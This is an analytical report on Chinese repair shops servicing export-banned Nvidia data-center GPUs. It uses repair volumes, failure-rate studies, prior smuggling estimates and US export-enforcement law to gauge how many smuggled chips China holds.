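# Shenzhen repair shops and the gray market for smuggled Nvidia GPUs in China

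## The repair shops that Reuters found, and why they exist

In July 2025 Reuters reported that about a dozen small companies in China were repairing Nvidia data-center chips that the United States bars from sale to China. The story, which BNN Bloomberg ran as *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*, rests largely on interviews with two of the companies, both in Shenzhen, the electronics hub next to Hong Kong. Repair shops need broken chips, so the trade is indirect evidence that a good number of banned chips are in use in China.

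The chips are mostly H100s, with some older A100s. Both are data-center GPUs (graphics processing units), processors built for AI work. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory chips that feed the processor data, sits in the same package as the processor. Server maker Supermicro's store page, *NVIDIA H100 PCIe Gen 5.0 x16 Graphics Card (GPU-NVH100-80)*, lists one H100 card with 80 gigabytes of HBM at an original price of $27,295.

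In September 2022 the US government put the A100 and H100 under export controls, which require a license to send them to China, to slow technical advances that the Chinese military could use. The H100 had not yet launched, but the A100 had been on the market for over two years. Some A100s in China therefore arrived lawfully, and a broken one in a Shenzhen repair shop was not necessarily smuggled. Nvidia had warned that $400 million in quarterly sales was at risk. It modified both chips and sold them in China under new names, according to Fortune (2023). The US government banned those versions too in 2023, and Nvidia followed with the H20, which Anton Shilov of Tom's Hardware describes as massively cut down.

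The United States considers a chip smuggled if it enters mainland China in breach of these rules, even if nobody broke Chinese law, which is often the case. Chinese law lets people buy, sell and repair Nvidia GPUs, and the trade newspaper DIGITIMES reported in July 2025 that it also lets them import the chips if they clear customs and pay the tax. The result is a gray market, where people openly trade goods that are contraband only under American export rules. Steve Burke, who runs the hardware-review outlet Gamers Nexus, spent about three weeks following this trade through Hong Kong, the mainland and Taiwan. He concluded in Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) that in China "it's just a market". Burke told the podcast ChinaTalk that one Shenzhen dealer had to ask him whether a certain gaming card was banned, and could not see how it was when the shops nearby were full of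 them.

### What the shops told Reuters

The first of the two firms had fixed gaming cards for 15 years before it took on AI chips in late 2024. AI orders grew enough that the owners set up a separate company, which now repairs up to 500 Nvidia AI chips a month. Its social media advertising shows a room with space for 256 servers, where staff recreate a customer's data center to check that repaired chips work. It charges 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per GPU, depending on the fault. The second firm rented out GPUs until 2025, then switched to fixing them. It says it can repair up to 200 chips a month, and it charges about 10 percent of a chip's original selling price. Repair shops generally test software, repair fans, diagnose and repair circuit boards and memory, and replace broken parts.

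The shops were getting busy in 2025 because GPUs were wearing out. Industry sources told Reuters that some of the H100s and A100s in China had run around the clock for years and that more of them were now failing. They said an Nvidia GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, depending on how heavily it is used and how well it is maintained. H100s that entered China in 2023 would have reached the lower end of that range in 2025.

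The figures need care because they come from anonymous sources who feared attention from American and Chinese authorities and had a service to advertise. The count of a dozen firms is an estimate by two competitors. "Up to 500" and "up to 200" are maximums, and the second describes capacity rather than completed work. The shops also fix "a range of other chips", so some repairs may not involve banned ones. Reuters does not mention the H200, the H100's successor, and gives no success rate. Retellings have dropped some of these qualifications. Shilov puts all dozen firms in Shenzhen, while Reuters places only its two sources there. Reuters took the trade's growth as evidence that smuggling has been significant, but that inference depends on failure rates as much as on the number of repairs.

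Burke got a closer look at a repair shop for Gamers Nexus' film, but it was not one of the two Reuters found. It is in Zhengzhou, almost six hours north of Shenzhen by high-speed train. The owner mainly fixes gaming cards for customers across China, who find him through the video site Bilibili, and his staff test about 50 cards a day. He saves the good components from dead boards for other repairs. On camera, his technicians rebuilt an RTX 4090, a gaming card that the United States also bars from China. They moved its processor from a worn-out board to a new one and doubled its memory from 24 to 48 gigabytes, which took about two hours.

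Burke told ChinaTalk that he realized what this meant for the export ban only while editing the footage. A shop like this isn't involved in smuggling or interested in it, but its repairs keep China's supply of controlled chips from shrinking each time a minor component burns out.

### How a repair goes

Nvidia's manuals, a repair company's price list and Burke's footage together give a fair idea of the order of the repair steps. Reuters did not follow a repair from start to finish.

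Diagnosis begins with the error log, where Nvidia's driver reports faults by number. Nvidia's *GPU Node Triage*, a public guide for data-center staff, pairs each number with a response. Number 79 means the GPU has "fallen off the bus", so the server can no longer reach it. Number 92 means an unusually high rate of small memory errors that the chip can still correct. For faults that may lie in the hardware, Nvidia's *GPU Debug Guidelines* recommends running the company's diagnostic programs. A customer with a warranty would then send the results to Nvidia and ask for a return. Nvidia's *RMA Process* (2023) describes a tool, included with the Linux driver, that gathers the logs for this request. The owner of a smuggled chip can run the same tool but cannot send the file to Nvidia for a return.

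Software narrows down the fault, and then someone has to examine the board. Ensei, a Hong Kong company with a workshop in Japan, takes X-rays to find cracked solder joints, according to its service page, *Datacenter GPU Repair*. It charges $350 for a diagnosis alone.

Many faults are small. Burke, speaking of video cards in general, told ChinaTalk that the part that fails is usually a MOSFET (a transistor that switches power) or a capacitor, and that a new one costs about three cents. For the A100 and H100, Shilov lists damaged or oxidized connector pins, failures in the board's power supply, and cracks in the solder under the processor package. He thinks the Shenzhen shops can probably fix all of these. Connector repairs are at the bottom of Ensei's price range of $2,000 to $8,000. 3DTested's *Troublesome 16-pin connector sidelines $30,000 H200 Hopper GPU* describes a case outside China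 in which a technician revived a $30,000 H200 card by repairing a power connector with bent pins.

A cheap part can also destroy an expensive one when it fails. Hassam Nasir, another Tom's Hardware writer, describes an RTX 4090 in which a failed MOSFET sent 12 volts straight through the processor. The technician had to replace the MOSFET and clear the short circuit before he could tell that the processor was dead. Presumably, technicians also work on some H100s before finding that the processor can't be saved.

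Memory faults are harder to repair. An Nvidia data-center GPU can replace a faulty row of memory with a spare, so early faults may require only a restart, but the number of spares is limited. Under NVIDIA's *RMA Policy*, a GPU qualifies for return if, for example, it needs another substitution in a bank of memory where it has already made eight, and Nvidia's diagnostic confirms the failure. On a gaming card, a shop can unsolder the bad memory chip and fit a new one, as the Zhengzhou technicians do. The memory on an A100 or H100 is harder to reach because the HBM shares a package with the processor, and both sit on an interposer, a slab of silicon that wires them together. Ensei advertises the replacement of single HBM stacks, at the top of its price range. That claim is questionable because the joints between the memory and the interposer are far finer than the solder balls under an ordinary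 package, and Ensei publishes no success rate. A shop that can't replace a stack has to treat the whole package as beyond repair.

The remaining step is to move the package from one board to another. In Gamers Nexus' film, a technician does this with an RTX 4090. He heated the board to 260°C for about five minutes and lifted the processor off. He cleaned it, used a stencil to place new solder balls on its underside, set it on the new board and heated it again until the solder melted. The shop reports that 99 percent of such swaps work, and its owner considers removing the processor the easy part. An H100 package is much bigger and also contains the memory, so that success rate may not apply to it.

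When the processor works but the board is ruined, such a swap requires a replacement board. The Zhengzhou shop buys new RTX 4090 boards from an outside supplier, but an H100 board would probably have to come from another broken H100. Shilov considers a unit beyond repair if the processor's silicon has cracked or the package has separated at the interposer, though he says such failures are relatively rare. That unit would run again only with a working package from another dead board. Because two H100s with different faults can be combined into one that works, even a unit with a dead chip has a price, and shops have a reason to keep every part.

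The next step is to test the chip under load. Nvidia's diagnostic software has four levels of testing, but Dell warns on a support page for its PowerEdge servers that these tests may miss faults that appear only in long runs or with particular workloads. A chip that starts up on the bench may still crash on its third day of training a model. Load testing is the sensible use for a room of 256 servers, and it is probably also what a customer with a full data center most wants to see before handing over a batch of chips.

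### What a repair is worth

TechSpot's *China sees surge in Nvidia AI chip repair businesses despite export bans* put the black-market price of an H100 in July 2025 at $45,000 to $53,000, and that of an A100 at $20,000 to $30,000. The first firm's fee of $1,400 to $2,800 is about 3 to 6 percent of the price of another H100, or 5 to 14 percent of the price of another A100. The second firm's 10 percent fee is similar, and would be about $2,700 on Supermicro's original price.

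Repair makes financial sense even under pessimistic assumptions. If the shop charges $2,800 whether or not it succeeds, half of all attempts fail, and a repaired chip lasts half as long as a new one, the owner pays $2,800 ÷ (0.5 × 0.5) = $11,200 for as much service as one new chip would give. That is about a quarter of the price of the cheapest gray-market H100, though it excludes shipping and lost working time. The business also looks good for the shop, which would bring in 5 to 10 million yuan ($700,000 to $1.4 million) a month from 500 repairs if it fills its capacity.

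In other countries, Nvidia usually replaces defective GPUs for free under a three-year warranty, but it cannot legally repair or replace restricted products in China. Buyers there have known this from the start. TechPowerUp, relaying a 2023 Reuters investigation, quoted a buyer whose A100 vendors had said "straight up" that there would be no warranty or support.

The missing warranty only partly explains the repair shops, since some independent repair trade would exist without the ban. Ensei offers H100 repairs to customers anywhere in the world, saying that Nvidia won't do them and that a replacement costs at least $25,000. The ban adds to the demand for repairs by removing the free replacement in the early years and raising the price of another chip. For instance, Ensei turns away the newer B200 because Nvidia's warranty still covers it, but the owner of a smuggled B200 needs a repair shop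 from the first day.

Owners could also replace their H100s with legal chips. Nvidia had just received permission to resume sales of the H20 when Reuters published its report, but a server with eight H20s was likely to cost more than 1 million yuan ($139,400), while repairing eight H100s cost at most 160,000 yuan. The H20 has extra memory bandwidth and suits inference (running a finished model), but companies that train large language models prefer H100s. Legal supply has also remained limited since then. Fadilpasic (2026), in *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch*, described the shipments that resumed in September 2026 as small and tightly controlled.

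Gray-market replacements have become much more expensive. In July 2025, traders told Reuters that customers were moving to the B200, which sold for more than 3 million yuan in an eight-GPU server. DIGITIMES put the markup at about 50 percent. Prices for the newer B300 nearly doubled between late 2025 and April 2026, as a crackdown on smuggling cut supply while Chinese technology companies kept buying, according to Reuters reporting carried by The Next Web (2026) and The Standard. The Financial Times found that the price of older A100 servers had tripled, as cited in Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*.

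The highest figures date from November 2026, after Nvidia restricted how much computing power its overseas partners could rent to Chinese customers. They appear in two Tom's Hardware articles, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) and *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026).

| When | Item | Price in yuan | Price in US dollars | Source |
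|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | One A100 | – | 20,000–30,000 | TechSpot |
| July 2025 | One H100 | – | 45,000–53,000 | TechSpot |
| July 2025 | Server with eight B200s | 3–3.5 million | 420,000–490,000 | DIGITIMES |
| Late 2025 | B300 server | about 4 million | – | The Next Web |
| April 2026 | B300 server | about 7 million | 1 million | The Standard |
| 2026, after April | A100 server | up to 600,000 | 82,000 | Tom's Hardware |
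| 2026, after April | B300 server | more than 8 million | 1.1 million | Tom's Hardware |
| Early November 2026 | B300 rack | – | 2.8 million | Downing |
| Late November 2026 | B300 server | – | up to 3.4 million | Ferreira |

The figure of more than $3 million comes from the Washington Post's reporting in Shenzhen, which Ferreira relayed, and is the top of a range of asking prices. Ferreira calculates a markup of five to six times, which implies a US price of roughly $570,000 to $680,000. That is close to the $550,000 list price The Next Web gave in April, so the quotes are probably for the same kind of machine, whether or not it is called a "rack". Buyers may pay less than the asking price. Stan (2026), in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, reported that thousands of B300s had come up for sale after a new US rule on remote access. With so many available,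 sellers may have to bargain.

The A100 price matters more to the repair shops because A100s are the ones now wearing out. Unless repair fees also tripled, fixing an A100 was a better deal in 2026 than when Reuters first reported on the subject.

### Is running these chips without Nvidia a "nonstarter"?

Nvidia disputes that any of this can work. A spokesperson told Reuters that only the company and its authorized partners can provide the service customers need, and that using restricted products without approved hardware, software and support is "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". TechSpot's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* reports that Nvidia warned again in 2026 that it would not service or support diverted systems, meaning those moved from an approved buyer or country to a forbidden one. Nvidia has an obvious interest in saying this, since it wants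 to deter buyers of smuggled chips and persuade Washington that smuggling is a minor problem.

The prices make the economic half of the claim very hard to believe. In 2025 buyers paid well over Supermicro's original price for H100s without a warranty, and by late 2026 dealers were asking several times the US price for B300 servers, also without a warranty. Some of those buyers may be speculators, but speculators need an eventual customer who plans to use the machine. Burke made a similar point to ChinaTalk about a group of alleged smugglers who, according to the US Justice Department, had taken in tens of millions of dollars before their arrest: "That much money is a pretty good starter." His example shows that smuggling is profitable, but not that the chips run well afterwards.

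Nvidia's technical claim is wrong about single chips but may be right about large clusters. Independent technicians can fix connectors, power parts and solder joints, and Reuters's industry sources say H100s and A100s have been running around the clock in China for years. But an owner without support pays for every failure, waits for every repair and loses any chip with a dead processor unless a donor can be found. A university lab with four A100s can tolerate that. When thousands of GPUs train one model in step, a single failure can stop the whole job, and frequent failures quickly become expensive. An operator of that size would want to know how long a repaired H100 runs before it breaks again, but neither Shenzhen firm gave Reuters a figure.

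## What repair volumes say about the number of smuggled chips

Estimating the number of smuggled chips from repair volumes requires a failure rate, which is unknown. The calculation is short, but most of its inputs are guesses.

### From repairs to chips

The formula is N = R × m / (f × q), where:

- N is the number of smuggled chips in China that are in use or could be
- R is the number of chips the shops repair in a year
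- m is the share of those repaired chips that came in through smuggling
- f is the number of failures needing repair per chip per year
- q is the share of those failures that reach the shops

In the simplest case, every repaired chip was smuggled and every failed chip goes to a shop, so m and q are both 1. At full capacity, the two firms in the Reuters story make 700 repairs a month, or 8,400 a year. If all twelve firms average 350 a month, the total is 50,400 a year. That average is an assumption, since nobody has published figures for the other ten.

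If a GPU needs repair every two to five years, as Reuters's sources said, then 20 to 50 percent of chips need repair each year. Dividing annual repairs by that rate gives 16,800 to 42,000 smuggled chips for the two firms and 100,800 to 252,000 for twelve. TechRadar's *Potentially tens of thousands of faulty Nvidia AI chips* uses a less cautious assumption, the first firm's maximum of 500 repairs a month, which would come to 72,000 a year across twelve firms.

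### How often does a GPU need repair?

Failure records from large computing clusters mostly show lower rates than the ones Reuters heard. The best-known record comes from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) counts 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 H100s. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), faulty GPUs caused 30.1 percent of them and faulty high-bandwidth memory 17.2 percent. Together, these are about 198 faults, which is an annual rate of 8 percent of the chips. Meta's own paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), attributes 58.7 percent of the interruptions to GPU problems of every kind, which raises the annual rate to 10 percent. At a middle value of 9 percent, the repair volume implies 93,000 smuggled chips for two firms and 560,000 for twelve.

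Meta has since reported a much lower rate. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a training job on about 32,000 GPUs with 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. Memory faults caused 22.9 percent of these interruptions and faulty GPU compute caused 7.4 percent. With eight GPUs in each server, the two causes together come to about 3.2 percent of chips per year. That figure leaves out faults in the connection between GPU and server, some of which began in the GPU. Meta credits part of the improvement to aggressively isolating malfunctioning GPUs, which is harder for an owner with no spares.

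| Source of the failure rate | Failures per chip per year | Smuggled chips, two firms | Smuggled chips, twelve firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters's sources, one repair every two years | 50% | 16,800 | 100,800 |
| Reuters's sources, one repair every five years | 20% | 42,000 | 252,000 |
| Meta's Llama 3 training | 9% | 93,000 | 560,000 |
| Meta's later job on 32,000 GPUs | 3.2% | 260,000 | 1.6 million |

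Data from other clusters don't resolve the difference between Meta's failure rate and the one Reuters heard. *From Detection to Recovery* reports 17 failures in 55 days on 504 GPUs, or 22 per 100 GPUs per year. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month at IBM, with many failures requiring repair by the vendor. If IBM counted individual GPUs, that is 24 to 60 percent a year, which matches what Reuters heard. If it counted servers with eight GPUs each, the rate per GPU is at most 3 to 7.5 percent a year, which is closer to Meta's.

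At the other extreme, Cao, Guo and colleagues ran 128 second-hand V100s (the generation before the A100) for a year (*DumpsterCluster*, 2026). Only eight of the 58 incidents they logged were true hardware failures, and only one of those was in a GPU. At a failure rate of one in 128 a year, the repair volumes of twelve firms would imply an implausible 6.5 million or so smuggled chips. The rate was bound to be low because the team had stress-tested its GPUs and removed weak ones before starting.

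Most of these studies count interruptions or errors, many of which never lead to a repair. *Leto* (2026) cites a study of 256 GPUs in which restarting the training processes resolved 73 percent of failures. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) examines two and a half years of errors on a University of Illinois system with 1,168 GPUs and finds that a reset or reboot clears many of them. If only a quarter of Meta's Llama 3 faults needed a technician, the rate would fall from 9 percent to about 2 percent, and every estimate based on it would quadruple.

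The failure rate also depends on the GPU model and how heavily it is used. *Leto* reports uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often on H100s as on A100s, possibly because the H100s had more memory. The studies also disagree about which part is least reliable. Salpekar and colleagues found that memory was the top cause of interruptions, while Cui and colleagues found it more than 30 times as reliable as the rest of the GPU, though their H100s were new and sat idle most of the time. A smuggled H100 that has run around the clock since 2023, perhaps in a badly cooled room, could fail more often than the GPUs in any of these studies.

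### Which way the errors push

Several of the simplifications make the smuggled stock look too big. The two firms quoted maximums, so R for the two of them is probably below 8,400. Some repaired chips were also legal. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese buyers legally bought about 198,000 A100s before the 2022 ban, and then about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s, the modified versions that were legal until 2023. These 435,000 chips are old enough to be failing, and any three-year warranty on the A100s had expired or was about to when Reuters published. However, both shops mostly fix H100s, so m is probably above one half.

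Repeat repairs can also make estimates of the number of smuggled chips too high. If a repaired chip breaks again sooner than a new one would, shops receive the same chip several times, which a failure rate taken from Meta's well-kept clusters doesn't account for.

Other simplifications cause the estimate to undercount smuggled chips. Large owners may employ their own technicians, and some failed units are scrapped or stripped for parts instead of being repaired. Each of these lowers q. There may also be repair shops that the two firms don't know about.

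Chip age probably affects the estimate most. H100s that arrived in 2024 had not reached the two-year mark by July 2025, and B200s had only just begun arriving. If half the smuggled chips were still too young to fail, the average failure rate would be half the rate for mature chips, and the true stock would be twice what the formula gives. A repair count from 2025 mainly reflects chips that entered China in 2023 or earlier and includes almost none of the most powerful ones.

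These errors could roughly cancel out. Suppose the shops run at half capacity, 60 percent of their repairs are on smuggled chips, half of all failures reach them, and half the stock is too new to fail. The corrected estimate of the stock is then 1.2 times the simple one. If only a quarter of failures reach the shops, it is 2.4 times the simple one, and there is no data to show which share is closer to the truth.

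The results in the table run from 16,800 to 1.6 million, which is too wide a range to call an estimate. Repair volumes do show that more than a few hundred banned chips reached China. Even if the two firms ran at half capacity and only half of their repairs were on smuggled chips, they would have handled about 2,100 smuggled chips a year, and most chips don't break in any given year. But repair volumes don't show whether the total was in the tens of thousands or the hundreds of thousands.

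### Estimates that start from the smuggling

Three research groups have estimated the number of smuggled chips without counting repairs. The first was the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Its 2025 paper, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, gives a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The estimate comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for the uncertain inputs to show how the result varies. The simulation covers two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers in third countries. In the other, front companies set up as real cloud providers, buy in bulk from server builders, and send some of the chips on to China.

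CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Where sellers gave a stock figure, the average was around 1,200 GPUs per server listing and 400 per card listing. The implied total was about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls this data patchy and likely unreliable. The total could be too high because two dealers can advertise the same shipment, and a dealer can advertise chips he only hopes to get. It could also be too low because listings exclude chips already sold.

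ChinaTalk built on CNAS's figure of 140,000 chips. It measures chips in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the computing power of one H100, so that different models can be added together. An A100 counts as about a third of an H100e and a B200 as about 2.5. ChinaTalk counted each of CNAS's chips as one H100e and added 312,000 H100e for 2025 from its own simulation, for a total of 452,000. A single case, in which US prosecutors accused Supermicro employees of diverting servers, had raised the 2025 figure by 30 percent, from 240,000.

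The most detailed estimate is in *Diversion and resale*, which the research institute Epoch AI published in April 2026. It puts the smuggled total through 2025 at 660,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI reasons that every smuggled chip has to be diverted from a legitimate supply chain and then sold to a buyer in China, so researchers can estimate the total from either diversions or sales.

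The diversion model starts with a list of allegations from indictments and news investigations, which add up to about 282,000 H100e. The cases involving Supermicro and the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed make up roughly nine tenths of this. Epoch lowers the total to account for claims that may be false or overstated and chips that may not have reached China, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling. Its median estimate is that 25 percent of diversion is detected, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The result is about 530,000 H100e.

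The resale model multiplies the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each one sells. Journalists supplied both inputs by going through online listings and calling vendors. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 stores, one of which said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. For 2024, Epoch uses a range of 38 to 150 vendors, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. With values near the middle, 75 vendors selling 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000. Some buyers import chips without a vendor, so Epoch scales the total up. Its median assumption is that vendors handle 82 percent of the trade, which raises 120,000 to about 146,000. Over both years, the full model gives about 700,000 H100 equivalents.

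Epoch also uses a Financial Times finding that more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips entered China between April and July 2025, while the H20 was under a US ban. Epoch converts this to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e, assuming a little over half were B200s. At that pace, fewer than 100,000 chips would enter China in a full year, about a third of Epoch's figure for 2025. But the Financial Times figure is a minimum, and Epoch is trying to include the sales that reporters missed.

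The repair formula estimates a number of chips, so its result is comparable to Epoch's chip count, not to the better-known figure of 660,000. The medians below all come from Epoch's comparison of the three estimates.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 |
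| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 |

The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS, and Epoch based much of its resale analysis on CNAS's method. Each estimate also depends heavily on an input that nobody can observe. Epoch's range for the detection rate alone is 10 to 80 percent.

The inputs Epoch describes do not include repair data, so the repair trade could in principle serve as a separate check. On Epoch's figures, about 300,000 smuggled chips would have been in China by mid-2025 if they arrived evenly through the year. For that stock, 8,400 repairs a year imply a failure rate of 2.8 percent, and 50,400 imply 17 percent. Both rates are plausible, but so are the rates of 8 and 50 percent implied by a stock of 100,000 chips. A few months of a shop's actual intake, by model and age, would probably narrow the estimate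 more than another count of online listings.

### Evidence from 2026

In September 2026, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025 in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with smuggling because the exporter in Malaysia has a legal reason to hide the chips and the importer in China does not. At the price per chip implied by Epoch's reading of the Financial Times figure, $3.2 billion would buy about 77,000 chips.

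The gap could also have innocent causes. Customs agencies may classify the same machine differently, or record servers that pass through a third place under different countries. Many servers also contain no AI chips. Still, Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes an October 2026 seizure of AI servers falsely declared as electric components and bound for another Asian country. The shipment was worth about 0.4 percent of the two-year gap.

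Procurement records are better evidence of who uses the chips than of how many there are. A Reuters story carried by BNN Bloomberg mentioned tenders showing that the Chinese government and military had bought banned Nvidia chips. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers have ties to the government and the defense industry. C4ADS also traced 50 shipments, worth $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. It says its findings almost certainly understate the total, since it counted only chips that the documents named. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* lists Tsinghua University among the institutions that have obtained restricted chips.

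Liu reported in *Nvidia's Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network* that the Israeli security firm Lava had found 32 B300s in October 2026 through monitoring systems linked to the network of China Telecom, a state-owned company. They would fill four eight-GPU servers. Lava could not pinpoint where the chips were, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, so the case is weaker evidence than a photograph of a server room would be.

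Nvidia responded that smuggling is "a drop in the bucket". Smuggled chips make up roughly 3 percent of the world's AI computing power by Epoch's median estimate, so they matter little to Nvidia's sales. But they make up about a third of China's computing power by Epoch's count, and about a quarter by ChinaTalk's figures, which leave out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The export controls are meant to limit what China has, so the Chinese share is the one that matters for judging them.

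### What repair adds to the stock

All three estimates count chips entering China without subtracting those that have since failed. ChinaTalk acknowledges this and adds that it is unclear how easily engineers outside Nvidia can fix the hardware. The repair shops partly answer that question, and their success rate affects how many of the smuggled chips still work.

If 100,000 H100s entered China in 2023 and 20 percent of the working chips failed each year, about 51,000 would still work after three years without repairs. If shops revived half of the failures, about 73,000 would. The repairs would be worth as much to China as smuggling in another 22,000 chips, without the need to get them past customs. At Meta's recent failure rate of 3.2 percent, repair would make much less difference, raising the number still working from about 91,000 to 95,000.

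Owners in China also have more reason to keep old chips running. Cao and colleagues say data centers typically retire GPUs after about three years, and they found 40-gigabyte A100s selling on eBay for $1,900 by March 2026. In China, though, the price of A100 servers tripled that year. The team's 128 V100s, two generations behind the H100, could still run a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. An H100 smuggled in 2023 may therefore still be in use in China long after an American data center would have replaced it.

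## What US enforcement can reach once a chip is in China

US law still applies to a smuggled H100 in a Shenzhen repair shop, but American officials cannot enter the shop. Almost all enforcement therefore takes place outside China, against the people who buy, relabel and ship the hardware.

### Does the law cover a repair?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US export controls, has ten general prohibitions in its regulations, and the tenth still applies after a chip has reached China. Under General Prohibition Ten, as set out in BIS's *General Prohibitions*, nobody may buy, sell, finance, store, use, transport or "otherwise service" an item while knowing that someone exported it in breach of the rules. Unlike General Prohibition Seven, which covers support for weapons programs and military intelligence, it is not limited to "U.S.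 persons", so on its face it applies to a Chinese technician in a Chinese shop.

General Prohibition Ten probably covers a repair shop's work even if "otherwise service" doesn't mean repair, because it also prohibits storing, using and buying. A shop that keeps a customer's H100 overnight is storing it, one that runs a load test is using it, and one that pays for a dead H100 to strip for parts is buying it. A lawyer for the shop could argue that "otherwise service", which follows "transport" and "forward", means helping a transaction along rather than fixing a machine, since General Prohibition Seven lists "maintenance" and "repair" by name.

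The prohibition applies only if there was an earlier violation, so US law doesn't normally stop a shop from fixing the A100s, A800s and H800s that Chinese buyers obtained legally. The chip also has to fall under US jurisdiction. A server shipped from the United States clearly does, and chips made in Taiwan can too, through a rule on foreign products made with American technology.

The shop must also know about the violation. Under the regulations, knowing includes being aware that a violation is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness when someone deliberately avoids the facts. An H100 repairer in Shenzhen would have difficulty denying it, since the United States restricted the chip before it launched. The Shenzhen dealer who had to ask Burke whether a gaming card was banned could deny it more plausibly.

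A shop that knowingly repairs smuggled H100s is probably breaking US law, although Chinese law allows the work. BIS has been willing to apply General Prohibition Ten to activity inside China. In May 2025 it warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world could violate the prohibition, because the chips were probably designed or made in breach of US controls. The same prohibition helps explain why Nvidia won't service diverted systems, since American prosecutors can reach Nvidia far more easily than they can reach the repair shops.

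### What BIS can do from outside

BIS can't inspect a Chinese workshop or seize a chip there unless the Chinese government cooperates, and it has little reason to help enforce a ban aimed at China. US prosecutors could in theory bring criminal charges, which carry up to 20 years in prison for each export violation. But the United States has no extradition treaty with China, so a repairer who stays in China faces little risk of arrest.

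BIS can also add a firm to its Entity List, which names foreign companies and people that others may not supply with American-controlled goods without a license. BIS often refuses these licenses. A listing can cripple a large chipmaker that depends on foreign equipment, but a repair shop needs much less. Burke's three-cent transistors and capacitors are ordinary electronic parts, and a shop can buy soldering equipment and microscopes inside China. BIS would also have to work out whom to list, since Reuters's sources were anonymous. If it listed the larger firm's AI repair company, the owners could presumably create another.

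The HBM in these chips looks like a better target for enforcement because only a few companies make it. BIS has controlled HBM exports to China since December 2024. The rule sets a limit on memory bandwidth relative to the size of the stack, and every stack in production at the time exceeded it. It also covers HBM from South Korea, which supplies most of it. A Shenzhen shop therefore can't lawfully order a new stack for a broken H100.

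Few repair shops could install a replacement HBM stack. A shop is more likely to take a whole package from another broken H100, which is already in China and so doesn't have to cross a border. General Prohibition Ten also covers that donor chip if someone smuggled it in, but BIS has no checkpoint at which to stop it. The HBM control probably makes broken H100s more valuable as a source of parts and has little effect on repairs that need only a connector or a power component.

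BIS has a small budget for the job. Congress gave the agency about $235 million for fiscal year 2026, up from $191 million the year before. That money pays for licensing, rule-writing and enforcement, covering chips and many other goods. In the largest smuggling case so far, prosecutors say servers worth more than twice that budget went to China within a few weeks.

### Where prosecutors make their cases

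The Florida case shows how much enforcement depends on timing. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), four people used a Tampa company called Janford Realtor to buy Nvidia chips and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Despite its name, the company never took part in a real estate transaction. An Alabama supplier provided chips, and more than $3.89 million arrived by wire from China.

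Prosecutors allege four exports in an indictment that they have yet to prove in court. In the first two, 400 A100s went to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped the other two, which involved 50 H200s and ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s. The government is asking the court for ownership of the 50 H200s, but the 400 A100s are out of its reach and may by now need repair. The bigger of the two Shenzhen firms could repair all 400 in a month, if its figures are right.

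The Supermicro case is far larger, and part of it has moved beyond accusation. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker, with Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Willy Sun, a broker they call a "fixer". The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* lays out the alleged scheme:

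- Liaw and Chang had a company in Southeast Asia order servers as if for its own use.
- Supermicro shipped the servers to Taiwan and then on to that company.
- A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.
- The group produced false records to show Supermicro's compliance staff that the servers had stayed in Southeast Asia.

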